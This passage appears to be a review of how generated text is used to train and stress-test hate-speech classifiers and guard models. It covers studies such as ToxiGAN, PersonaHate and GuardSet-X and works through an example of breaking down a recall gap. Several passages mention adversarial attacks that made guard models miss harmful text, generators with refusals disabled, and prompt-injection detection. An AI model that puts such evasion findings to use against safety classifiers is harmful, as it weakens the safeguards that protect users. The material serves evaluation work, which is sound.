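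*ToxiLab* (2024) compared prompting a generator with fine-tuning it first. A small classifier trained with text from a prompted Mistral 7B reached an F1 of 0.608 on hate speech and 0.534 on sexual content. Fine-tuning Mistral on a mixture of hateful, violent and sexual texts raised the scores to 0.672 and 0.835. Fine-tuning it on hate speech alone lowered the hate speech score to between 0.540 and 0.590.

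The fine-tuned generator also repeated itself and seemed to have memorized some phrases, so part of the gain may come from human text that it copied. The paper gives no score for a classifier trained on human data alone, so its results don't show how close training on generated text comes to training on human text.

In *ToxiGAN*, Li, Fillies and Paschke (2026) generate toxic text with small neural networks, one for each type of toxicity, and use a language model only to supply neutral sentences. Another network is trained to distinguish the generated toxic text from real text. Training alternates between moving the toxic text away from the neutral sentences in meaning and making it look more like real toxic text. For each of four hate speech datasets, the team kept half of the training set and filled the other half in various ways. The table shows the average F1 on hate, in percent, for two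 classifiers.

| Filling for the missing half | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44.0 | 46.4 |
| The real texts | 46.4 | 48.8 |
| ToxiGAN | 46.7 | 48.4 |
| Mistral 7B, shown five examples | 45.5 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o | 43.9 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 42.7 | 45.6 |
| Random word changes | 45.4 | 47.0 |

ToxiGAN's texts were about as useful for training as the real ones, and slightly more useful with BERT. Since they can't be more realistic than real text, something besides realism must affect how useful a text is. Swapping synonyms and shuffling words (last row) makes a post less natural, but it still gave BERT more than half the benefit of the real texts. ToxiGAN also learned from the same datasets that supplied the tests, including the Waseem collection, so some of its gain on that collection may come from cues such as football vocabulary.

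PersonaHate, from November 2026, is the strongest evidence in favour of generated text. Zhang and colleagues trained DeBERTa-v3, a small language model, on 67,452 generated texts and no human hate speech. Its F1 averaged 73.7% on three human datasets (Davidson, MHS and HateXplain, which contains posts from Twitter and Gab), compared with 73.8% for LFTW, a classifier trained on examples that people wrote to fool it. A classifier can evidently learn much of what it needs from generated text. The training data still reflects some human influence, because the team based many personas on real posts from the forum 4chan and used HateXplain to choose its labelling rule.

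On the generated texts of HateBench, however, DeBERTa-v3 scored 88.9%. The team also took four classifiers that had already learned from human text and trained them further on PersonaHate. The paper reports gains averaged over all four test sets, but nearly all of the improvement was on the generated one:

| Classifier | HateBench, before | HateBench, after | Human sets, before | Human sets, after |
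|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detoxify (BERT) | 75.4 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 71.6 |
| Detoxify (RoBERTa) | 78.1 | 87.1 | 69.1 | 69.8 |
| LFTW | 79.4 | 87.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |
| Cardiff's Twitter model | 82.7 | 87.1 | 77.1 | 76.3 |

The average gain was 8.3 points on HateBench and about half a point on the human sets. PersonaHate's texts therefore seem more similar to other generated texts than to human posts. Machine style may not be the only reason, since PersonaHate and HateBench also cover the same 34 identity groups.

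### Good training scores from unrealistic text

In *Rise and Pitfalls of Synthetic Data for Abusive Language Detection*, Casula (2024) measured how realistic generated texts were and how well the same texts worked as training data. Three language models paraphrased about 30,000 posts from MHS, and Casula trained classifiers on the paraphrases alone. Training on Mixtral's paraphrases lowered macro F1 on MHS itself from 0.81 to 0.75, but raised it from 0.51 to 0.69 on a set of tweets on other topics and from 0.39 to 0.67 on HateCheck.

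The paraphrases were nonetheless poor imitations of human posts. Two annotators who knew generated text well told the two apart with 88% accuracy, compared with 75% for always answering "generated". One model turned a crude complaint about queer feminists into a request to "kindly halt this conduct". The annotators also relabelled 3,000 paraphrases and found that almost half no longer had the original label, mostly because a hateful post had become harmless. More than a third no longer mentioned the target group.

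Casula suggests that the paraphrases helped on other datasets because they added variety. The wrong labels may also have helped, because a classifier trained on mild texts labelled hateful will flag more texts, and the one trained on the original posts apparently flagged too few outside MHS. When Casula removed the paraphrases whose labels differed from a classifier's predictions, most of the gain disappeared, and the scores fell to 0.53 on the tweets and 0.36 on HateCheck. But this filter also cut the hateful share of the training data from 26% to 3%, so the drop doesn't prove that the wrong labels helped.

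### How refusals shape what generators write

Casula's polite paraphrases are probably due in part to safety training, which affects what a model writes as well as whether it answers. When *ToxiLab* prompted open models for hate speech, Llama 2 and Bloom produced a valid example at most 10% of the time and Gemma refused, while Mistral and Vicuna succeeded at least 85% of the time. Even the fine-tuned generator sometimes wrote lines such as "Sir, I would like to insult you, but I must remain polite."

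A low refusal rate doesn't mean that the answers are harmful. In PersonaHate, half of the prompts asked for a character's negative views of a group. GPT-4o mini answered 70.5% of all prompts, but six automatic judges, voting together, found only 3.6% of its answers hateful. Llama 3.1 8B answered 99.2%, and 18.7% of its answers were hateful. By these figures, the three commercial generators wrote only about 5% of the hateful texts, and five small open models wrote the rest. (Another table in the paper puts GPT-4o mini's hateful share at 7% to 21%, depending on the kind of persona, and the paper does not explain the difference.)

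As in the persona study, refusals probably keep the most severe texts out of a test set, while toned-down answers stay in. A filter that looks for phrases such as "I cannot" will not remove those answers, so people have to check the labels.

Li and colleagues blame such toned-down text for the poor results with OpenAI's models. On HateXplain, adding GPT-4o's texts lowered BERT's F1 on hate from 34.6% to 29.3%. Their explanation is plausible, but they measured the toxicity of ToxiGAN's output and not GPT-4o's, so the cause could also be a poor match with the dataset's categories. Preventing refusals doesn't guarantee variety. Pletenev and colleagues had disabled refusals, but Qwen3 32B still relied heavily on one swearword.

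### What diversity measures can show

Researchers often defend a generated dataset by showing that it is diverse. They may count distinct words, measure how much the texts overlap, or calculate the distances between their embeddings. None of these measures compares the content with what people write. Random words from a dictionary would score as very diverse, and the strings of random characters that ToxiLab's generator sometimes produced would also raise the count of distinct words.

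Generated text can even be more diverse than human text. *Do LLMs produce texts with "human-like" lexical diversity?*, a study of ordinary writing, found an average of 249 different words in the generated texts and 131 in the human texts. The generated texts were longer, but they also had more variety within stretches of equal length. Casula measured diversity with MTLD, which is roughly the number of words a text runs before it becomes repetitive. MTLD rose from 52 for the original MHS posts to 65 or 66 for the paraphrases, even though the paraphrases were less realistic, with terms such as "individuals" in place of many of the swearwords.

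The result can also depend on how much text the researcher counts. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) compared real tweets with tweets from simulated users. As the number of tweets grew, the generated tweets became less lexically diverse than the real ones. A generator can vary its words within each text but still repeat them across texts.

Embeddings have a similar limit. In PersonaHate, texts from general-purpose personas were more spread out than texts from personas based on 4chan posts, with an average distance of 0.62 against 0.51. But only 6.8% of the texts from general-purpose personas were hateful, compared with 21.3% of the texts from 4chan-based personas. The wider spread probably reflects a wider range of topics and speakers rather than more kinds of hate.

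Low diversity is more informative. If 1,000 test items are close variations on 50 sentences, they provide little more evidence than the 50 sentences alone, and the usual margin of error for 1,000 items is far too narrow. A comparison of diversity with human text should use the same number of texts, of similar length, and count insults and slurs separately from other words.

### What generated test sets lack and what they can supply

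Generated test sets are likely to contain too few slurs and rare insults, and too little severe abuse. They may also lose sarcasm. Some sarcastic posts in Casula's data became sincere when a model paraphrased them, which made harmless posts appear hateful. References to gender, race and sexuality declined more than those to religion or disability, so a set of paraphrases can under-represent the groups that the original dataset covered best. High recall on a generated test set is weak evidence that a classifier will catch crude or severe abuse from people.

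Generators are better suited to producing hostile text that doesn't depend on slurs. Condescending language was the only category where results improved in the 2024 experiments, and training on ToxiGen's implicit statements improved classifiers' performance on human-written text. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, also reports that generated training data helped most with implicit toxicity.

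Generated text can also help train classifiers on subjects too new to have much labelled data. Zhang and colleagues generated 540 texts about six recent topics, including mask-wearing, vaccines and the war in Ukraine, and trained three models on them. F1 on an existing benchmark of hate about these topics rose from 63% to 70% for LFTW, from 61% to 73% for Cardiff's model and from 61% to 77% for Llama 3.1 8B. The experiment had no control group of 540 texts on older topics, so some of the gain may have come from the models learning to flag more text. Still, texts that help a classifier with a new topic probably contain some of the arguments and vocabulary that a test on that topic should include.

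Many languages have a more lasting shortage of human-written examples. *Hate Speech Detection in Limited Data Contexts using Synthetic Data Generation* (Khullar, Nkemelu and colleagues, 2023) used a handful of English examples to generate Hindi and Vietnamese ones, keeping the hateful sentiment but changing the targets. This could provide a first test where none exists, but native speakers would have to check that each text is hateful and that someone might write it. A direct translation of an English insult may be odd rather than hateful, so a classifier that doesn't flag it hasn't necessarily missed any hate.

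## How to build and read a stress test with generated data

A generated text can be mislabeled, fall outside the classifier's definition of harm, or expose a real weakness in the classifier. To tell these cases apart afterwards, a tester has to plan for them while building the test.

### The policy and the plan

The tester starts by writing down the policy, the rules for which texts count as harmful. Published definitions differ widely. In Zhang and colleagues' survey of harmful content, one definition treats any profanity as offensive, while Meta's requires an attack on people for a trait such as race, caste or serious illness. A film review full of swearwords would violate only the first.

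The policy should be clear enough that two strangers applying it would usually agree. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) note in *CoPE* that platforms write rules for front-line moderators this way, leaving as little as possible to personal judgement. If the classifier accepts a written policy, the tester should give it the exact text that the human reviewers get. If the classifier has a fixed definition of harm, the tester should record which texts fall outside that definition, as much of the trolling in the persona study did.

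Next, the tester lists the policy's categories (such as threats or hate speech) and the styles in which people express them (open insults, sarcasm, coded language, altered spelling), then decides how many texts to generate for each combination. Without such a plan, a generator mostly writes typical examples. *BARRED* (2026), which presents a method for training guard models on custom policies, also describes this problem.

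The names of the styles need definitions too. Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard missed 18.9% of "explicit" harm and 83.0% of "implicit" harm. The first figure equals its average miss rate on violence and self-harm, and the second is almost exactly its average on harassment, profanity and threats, so they seem to have counted profanity as implicit. The mix of the two groups strongly affects this model's overall result. It would catch 68% of the texts in a test set that was four-fifths "explicit" and 30% in one that was four-fifths "implicit".

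### Generating harmful and harmless texts

Several generators are better than one, partly because a classifier may recognize the style of a related model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested guard models and general-purpose models on 1,100 harmful prompts, 380 of them written by a model from the Mistral family. In the first run, a small Mistral model caught about 97% of the harmful prompts, far more than any other system. After another model paraphrased the 380 generated prompts, the small Mistral model's score fell to 94%, while no other system's score changed much.

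A three-point drop on the whole set means a drop of roughly nine points on the generated prompts. The paraphrasing may also have changed the meaning of some prompts, and the team did not test separately for a recognizable style. A tester with three or four unrelated generators can look for the same effect by comparing each classifier's recall on each generator's texts.

Every generator should also write harmless texts on the same topics and in the same style as the harmful ones. Otherwise a classifier that flags anything machine-written would look excellent. To train Qwen3Guard, Qwen Team generated pairs of similar prompts, such as requests for instructions to make a bomb and to make a cake. The same method works for tests, though the cake request would be an easy test case and a question about how disposal teams make bombs safe would be harder.

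The tester can also check whether an irrelevant feature of the texts predicts their labels. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026), a project on classifying legal communications, does this by training a simple classifier on surface features such as length or the presence of a phrase. If that classifier predicts the real labels better than it predicts randomly shuffled ones, the texts contain a shortcut. The project also plants known shortcuts to make sure the check detects them.

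The tester has to remove refusals before anyone scores the texts, and the reviewers can pick out any polite half-answers that remain. The tester should also report the refusal rate for each generator and category. Replacing refusals with extra texts from an easier category would change the mix of categories in the test.

### Labels from people who haven't seen the prompts

Reviewers should see the policy, the text and any context that the classifier receives, but not the generation prompt, the intended label or the classifier's score. They should see generated and human texts mixed together in random order. Two reviewers read each text, and a third decides when they disagree. Each reviewer chooses one of three verdicts: the text breaks the policy, it is harmful in a way the policy doesn't cover, or it is harmless. For texts that break the policy, reviewers also record the category and style.

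If there are too many texts to label by hand, a language model can label them and people can check a random sample. *NodeSyn* (Rashid, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate 4,459 chatbot replies to questions about medicine and self-harm. The researchers calculated that checking 354 ratings would measure the error rate to within 5 percentage points. They checked 700 and found 60 errors, a rate of 8.6% with a margin of 1.9 points. With that many labeling errors, a gap of a few points between two test sets could come from the labels alone.

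For *DynaGuard* (2025), a guard model that follows user-written policies, three people checked 743 generated conversations from the training data. The sample favoured long, difficult cases. Cohen's kappa between the people and the generated labels was 0.85 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). They agreed on about 93% of the conversations, given that the two labels were nearly equally common. ToxiGen's prompt labels were much worse, so a tester can't assume that another dataset's error rate applies to their own.

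### The threshold and the human comparison

The tester should fix the threshold before scoring either test set, using harmless human posts that are in neither. Suppose a platform can tolerate false alarms on 2% of harmless posts. The tester scores 2,000 such posts and picks the threshold that 40 of the scores exceed. This makes classifiers comparable even if their scores are calibrated differently, and avoids tuning the threshold on the test texts, as the HateBench replication probably did.

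The same rule applies to models with preset modes. Qwen Team's average for English prompts uses the higher score from Qwen3Guard's strict and loose modes on each public test set, according to a note under the results. For the 8B model, this gives an average F1 of 90.0%. Using either mode on every test set gives about 86%, slightly below the 87.0% of a rival model, PolyGuard-Qwen.

The generated texts also need a matched set of human-written texts, with the same categories and styles, similar lengths and the same amount of context. The existing labels on the human texts will seldom follow the new policy, so reviewers have to relabel them. This is feasible on a large scale, since *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) built its benchmark by relabelling existing safety datasets in two phases, with people settling the difficult cases.

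### Margins and a private portion

A single recall figure hides too much, so the results should list recall by category and by generator, each with the number of texts and a margin of error. For a recall of r on n texts, the usual 95% margin is

1.96 × √(r × (1 − r) / n).

At 70% recall, the 95% margin of error is plus or minus 9 points with 100 harmful texts and 4.5 points with 400. The margin is wider if many of the texts are close variations on each other.

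The formula fails when the measured error rate is zero. In BELLS-O, Qwen3Guard caught 94.9% of the harmful prompts in strict mode and flagged none of the 300 harmless ones. Its actual false positive rate could still be as high as 1%, which is too high for a platform where harmful posts are as rare as in HateDay.

Waibl and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare two classifiers on the same texts. The test counts only the texts on which the classifiers disagree, since a text that both catch does not show which is better.

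The tester should keep about a fifth of the texts private so that developers can't train on them. These texts should be chosen at random, because otherwise they may be easier than the rest. *PolicyGuard* (2026) tested a filter that stops coding assistants from leaking confidential data. The filter scored 100% on 217 hidden prompts that the policy's author had never seen, which the paper takes as strong evidence against overfitting. But the filter made 30 errors on the 927 prompts of the main test set. At that error rate, it would have had about a 1 in 1,000 chance of making no errors on the hidden prompts, so they were almost certainly easier.

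### A worked example

In an invented example, a classifier catches 900 of 1,000 harmful texts in a public test set and 500 of 1,000 in a generated one. Its recall is 90% on the public set and 50% on the generated set, a gap of 40 points.

Reviewers then read the generated texts. They find that 200 are harmless, and the classifier had flagged 50 of these. Another 200 are harmful but outside the policy, and the classifier had flagged 30 of these. The remaining 600 break the policy, and the classifier had flagged 500 − 50 − 30 = 420 of them, or 70%. The reviewers also confirm that all 1,000 public texts break the policy.

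Sorting the remaining texts by style gives this:

| | Public texts | Recall | Generated texts | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 800 | 95% | 120 | 95% |
| Implicit | 200 | 70% | 480 | 63.75% |
| All | 1,000 | 90% | 600 | 70% |

The public set is 80% explicit and the generated set is 80% implicit. To remove this difference, the tester calculates what the generated recall would be with the public mix: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 63.75% = 88.75%. Each correction accounts for part of the gap:

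| Correction | Generated recall afterwards | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | |
| Remove harmless texts (wrong labels) | 56.25% | 6.25 points |
| Remove texts outside the policy (definition) | 70% | 13.75 points |
| Reweight to the public mix | 88.75% | 18.75 points |
| Difference that remains | 88.75%, against 90% | 1.25 points |

The 6.25 points from wrong labels are a fault of the test. The classifier correctly left 150 of the harmless texts unflagged. It wrongly flagged the other 50, which count as successes in the raw score.

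The 13.75 points that come from the definition don't count against the classifier either, but they may matter to the platform. If its moderators want to remove the 200 texts outside the policy, they need a broader policy and perhaps another classifier.

The 18.75 points from the mix reflect a weakness already present on the public set. The classifier misses 60 of the 200 implicit human texts there, but its 95% recall on the 800 explicit ones keeps the average at 90%. On human posts with the generated set's mix, its recall would be 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 70% = 75%. A platform with mostly implicit abuse should therefore expect recall of about 75%, even without any machine-written text.

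Only the last 1.25 points are a loss on comparable texts. They come entirely from implicit harm, which makes up one-fifth of the public mix and where recall is 6.25 points lower on the generated texts.

The size of each part depends on choices that the tester should report. If the tester removes the texts outside the policy first, definition accounts for 8.75 points and wrong labels for 11.25, which still add up to 20. If the tester reweights the public set to match the generated mix instead, the mix accounts for 15 points and the loss on comparable texts for 5. Recall for each style doesn't change, so it should always appear beside the breakdown.

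The 6.25-point difference on implicit texts could also be chance. Its 95% margin is

1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / 200 + 0.6375 × 0.3625 / 480) ≈ 0.077,

or 7.7 points. The true difference could be anywhere from about 14 points lower on the generated texts to about 1 point higher. More generated texts would not settle the question, because the 200 human texts contribute a margin of 6.4 points on their own. The tester needs more implicit human posts. With about 900 implicit texts in each set, a true difference of this size would show up in roughly four tests out of five.

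The example leaves out false positives. Recall can also fall because the classifier gives lower scores to all generated text, harmful or not, as HateBERT did on GPT-HateCheck. The tester can detect this by comparing the false positive rates on generated and human-written harmless texts.

### GuardSet-X and benchmarks built from policies

*GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) automated much of this procedure. A web-browsing program collected more than 150 policies from social media platforms, employers, regulators and professional bodies. Language models turned them into more than 1,000 rules, each forbidding one kind of conduct, and grouped these into over 400 categories. For each rule, models with little safety training wrote texts that broke it, some blatantly and some subtly. A model then edited each harmful text as little as possible to give it a harmless purpose, such as education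 or satire. The dataset contains more than 100,000 texts from eight fields, including social media, finance and law.

Since every text belongs to a rule, a developer can see which rules a classifier fails to enforce. On Instagram's policies, the average F1 of the 19 classifiers tested was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity.

The labels come from the instructions, so a text written to break a rule counts as unsafe and its edited version as safe. Some labels are bound to be wrong, because a hateful joke, for example, doesn't always become acceptable when a model rewrites it as satire. Many rules also fall outside the definitions that the classifiers use. OpenAI's omni-moderation caught 10.5% of the texts about data protection and 4.8% of those about legal practice, two subjects for which it has no category.

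The harmless twins are the most useful part of the benchmark because some scores would be misleading without them. Kang and colleagues report a higher average F1 for the smaller version of Llama Guard 3 (0.485) than for the larger one (0.423), and conclude that larger guard models aren't always better. But half of the texts are unsafe, and the smaller model's F1 and recall imply a precision of 48% to 50% in every field, so it did no better than a coin toss, which would score an F1 of 0.5. Flagging every text would score 0.67. On texts modelled on messaging and posting platforms such as Instagram and X, the larger model caught 49% of the harmful texts and flagged about 12% of the harmless ones, while the smaller model flagged about 45% of both.

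The team also concludes that guard models are biased towards avoiding false alarms, because average precision on social media texts was 70% and average recall only 48%. On a balanced test set, a classifier with those averages would flag about 20% of the harmless texts. That rate is too high to call the models cautious about flagging, although some of the twins are difficult and others may have wrong labels.

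Most classifiers did better on conversations than on single messages, by more than 5 F1 points on average, so it makes sense to compare human and generated texts only in the same format. The team also added adversarial text to harmful examples that all five of the best models had caught, so any new misses came from the attack. WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, then missed 20% of them, and IBM's 5B Granite Guardian missed 93%. Attacking the harmless twins in the same way would show whether WildGuard resists the attack or flags any text that looks like one.

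### How developers used generated test data in 2025 and 2026

Developers have used generated text more for training than for testing. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) describe NVIDIA's method for generating jailbreaks, refusals and examples of rare harms. They say it is suitable for both training and test sets, but their main results come from public benchmarks. They also ran the model on harmless forms, charts and diagrams, and found that scanned documents caused most of the false alarms.

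In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) trained small guard models for two JPMorgan tools, a search engine for financial reports and a chatbot for questions about cash management. The training data combined real harmless queries with generated harmful ones, so a model could learn to tell them apart by their machine-written style. A test set built the same way would give such a model a high score. The team therefore tested only on real queries that people had labelled.

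On those queries, the best small model reached a macro F1 of 0.92 for detecting prompt injection, compared with 0.73 for GPT-5.2. The small model did worse at detecting off-topic questions, with a macro F1 of 0.66, though GPT-5.2 scored only 0.45. The small model's accuracy on this task was 76%, slightly below the 77% that a program would have scored by flagging nothing. The test set had only 46 off-topic questions, so the margins of error are also wide.

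Model-written text is the real input for a classifier that screens chatbot replies, not a substitute for it. Qwen Team built a test set of such text by collecting several reasoning models' answers and written-out reasoning in response to prompts from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset. People then labelled the results. The 4B Qwen3Guard reached an F1 of 84.0% on this set, and Llama Guard 4 reached 59.3%. Qwen Team had trained Qwen3Guard on similar reasoning text, which probably helped.

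*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Nandwana, Lim and colleagues, 2025) describes how Roblox, a games platform popular with children, tested replies against its own rules. Staff tried to provoke a language model into breaking the rules, and three policy experts labelled each of the 2,872 exchanges. Roblox's guard model scored an F1 of 79.6% and GPT-4o scored 66.3%. Llama Guard 3 scored 3.5%, although it had scored between 54% and 85% on five public sets of replies.

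Part of that collapse comes from different definitions of a violation. Roblox restricts talk about political figures and attempts to direct users to other sites, and these two categories make up 148 of the 892 violations. But an F1 of 3.5% means that Llama Guard 3 caught only about 2% of all violations, even though the set also contains 85 examples of hate speech and 90 of terrorism or extremism. The replies may have been mild, or the team may have run the model incorrectly. Results by category would help explain the low score, but only for the larger categories, because eight of the 22 have fewer than ten examples and intellectual property has just one.

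OpenAI tested its gpt-oss-safeguard models on an internal set but didn't describe where the texts came from. The larger model scored 46.3% there, compared with F1 scores of about 80% on two public sets. These scores aren't directly comparable, because a text in the internal set counts as correct only if the model applies several policies to it without a mistake. OpenAI doesn't say how many policies it used, but a model that was right 90% of the time on each of seven unrelated policies would score 48%.

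Some developers judge a generated test set by how many failures it causes. Rashid and colleagues consider their generated questions better than human-written ones because chatbots failed on them more often, up to five times as often in one comparison. Such questions help find problems, but they can't show how common those problems are, and neither can texts chosen because a classifier missed them. But in BELLS-O, where reviewers kept only clear-cut cases, the generated prompts were slightly easier than the rest for 20 of 24 systems, by a median of 2.8 points.

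### What to do with the failures

People should read the missed texts before anyone retrains the classifier. In the worked example, the classifier missed 6 explicit and 174 implicit generated texts. Reviewers can sort the 174 by pattern, such as sarcasm or hints at a group's supposed criminality, and look for the same patterns among the 60 implicit human-written texts it also missed. Patterns that appear in both sets are the safest to work on first. A pattern found only in generated text may be real but rare, or it may be an artifact of one generator.

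If the classifier reads a written policy, a clearer rule or an added example may be enough to fix its errors. Other classifiers need new training data. OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, so a dedicated classifier may be worth training for complex harms.

The training texts should be new examples of the patterns, not the test items. They should include human posts wherever the team can find them, and harmless texts from the same generators so that the classifier doesn't learn to treat machine style as a sign of harm.

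Roblox's results show that generated training data can improve a model's performance on tests other than the one that prompted it. Without the generated data, the model's score on Roblox's own test set fell from 79.6% to 20.3%. Its F1 also fell on public sets, from 70.3% to 49.2% on OpenAI's 2022 moderation set and from 79.1% to 74.8% on ToxicChat. Removing the generated data also cut the training set from about 384,000 examples to 210,000, so some of the benefit may have come simply from having more examples.

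A retrained classifier needs a full retest, because gains in one category can come with losses in another. On GuardSet-X's Instagram texts, the average F1 of the Llama Guard models rose from 0.294 for the first version to 0.605 for the fourth, and F1 on misinformation rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in version 3 to 0.734 in version 4.

Retraining usually shifts a classifier's scores, so the tester has to set the threshold again at the same false positive rate. The retest should use human posts that played no part in the training and a fresh generated set, with new seed texts and at least one new generator. If recall on implicit harm in the worked example rises from 63.75% to 85% on the fresh generated texts but only from 70% to 71% on the human posts, the classifier has mostly learned how generators write, and the platform's users will notice little difference.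 If recall on the human posts also rises to 80%, the retraining has fixed part of the weakness that didn't show in the public average.
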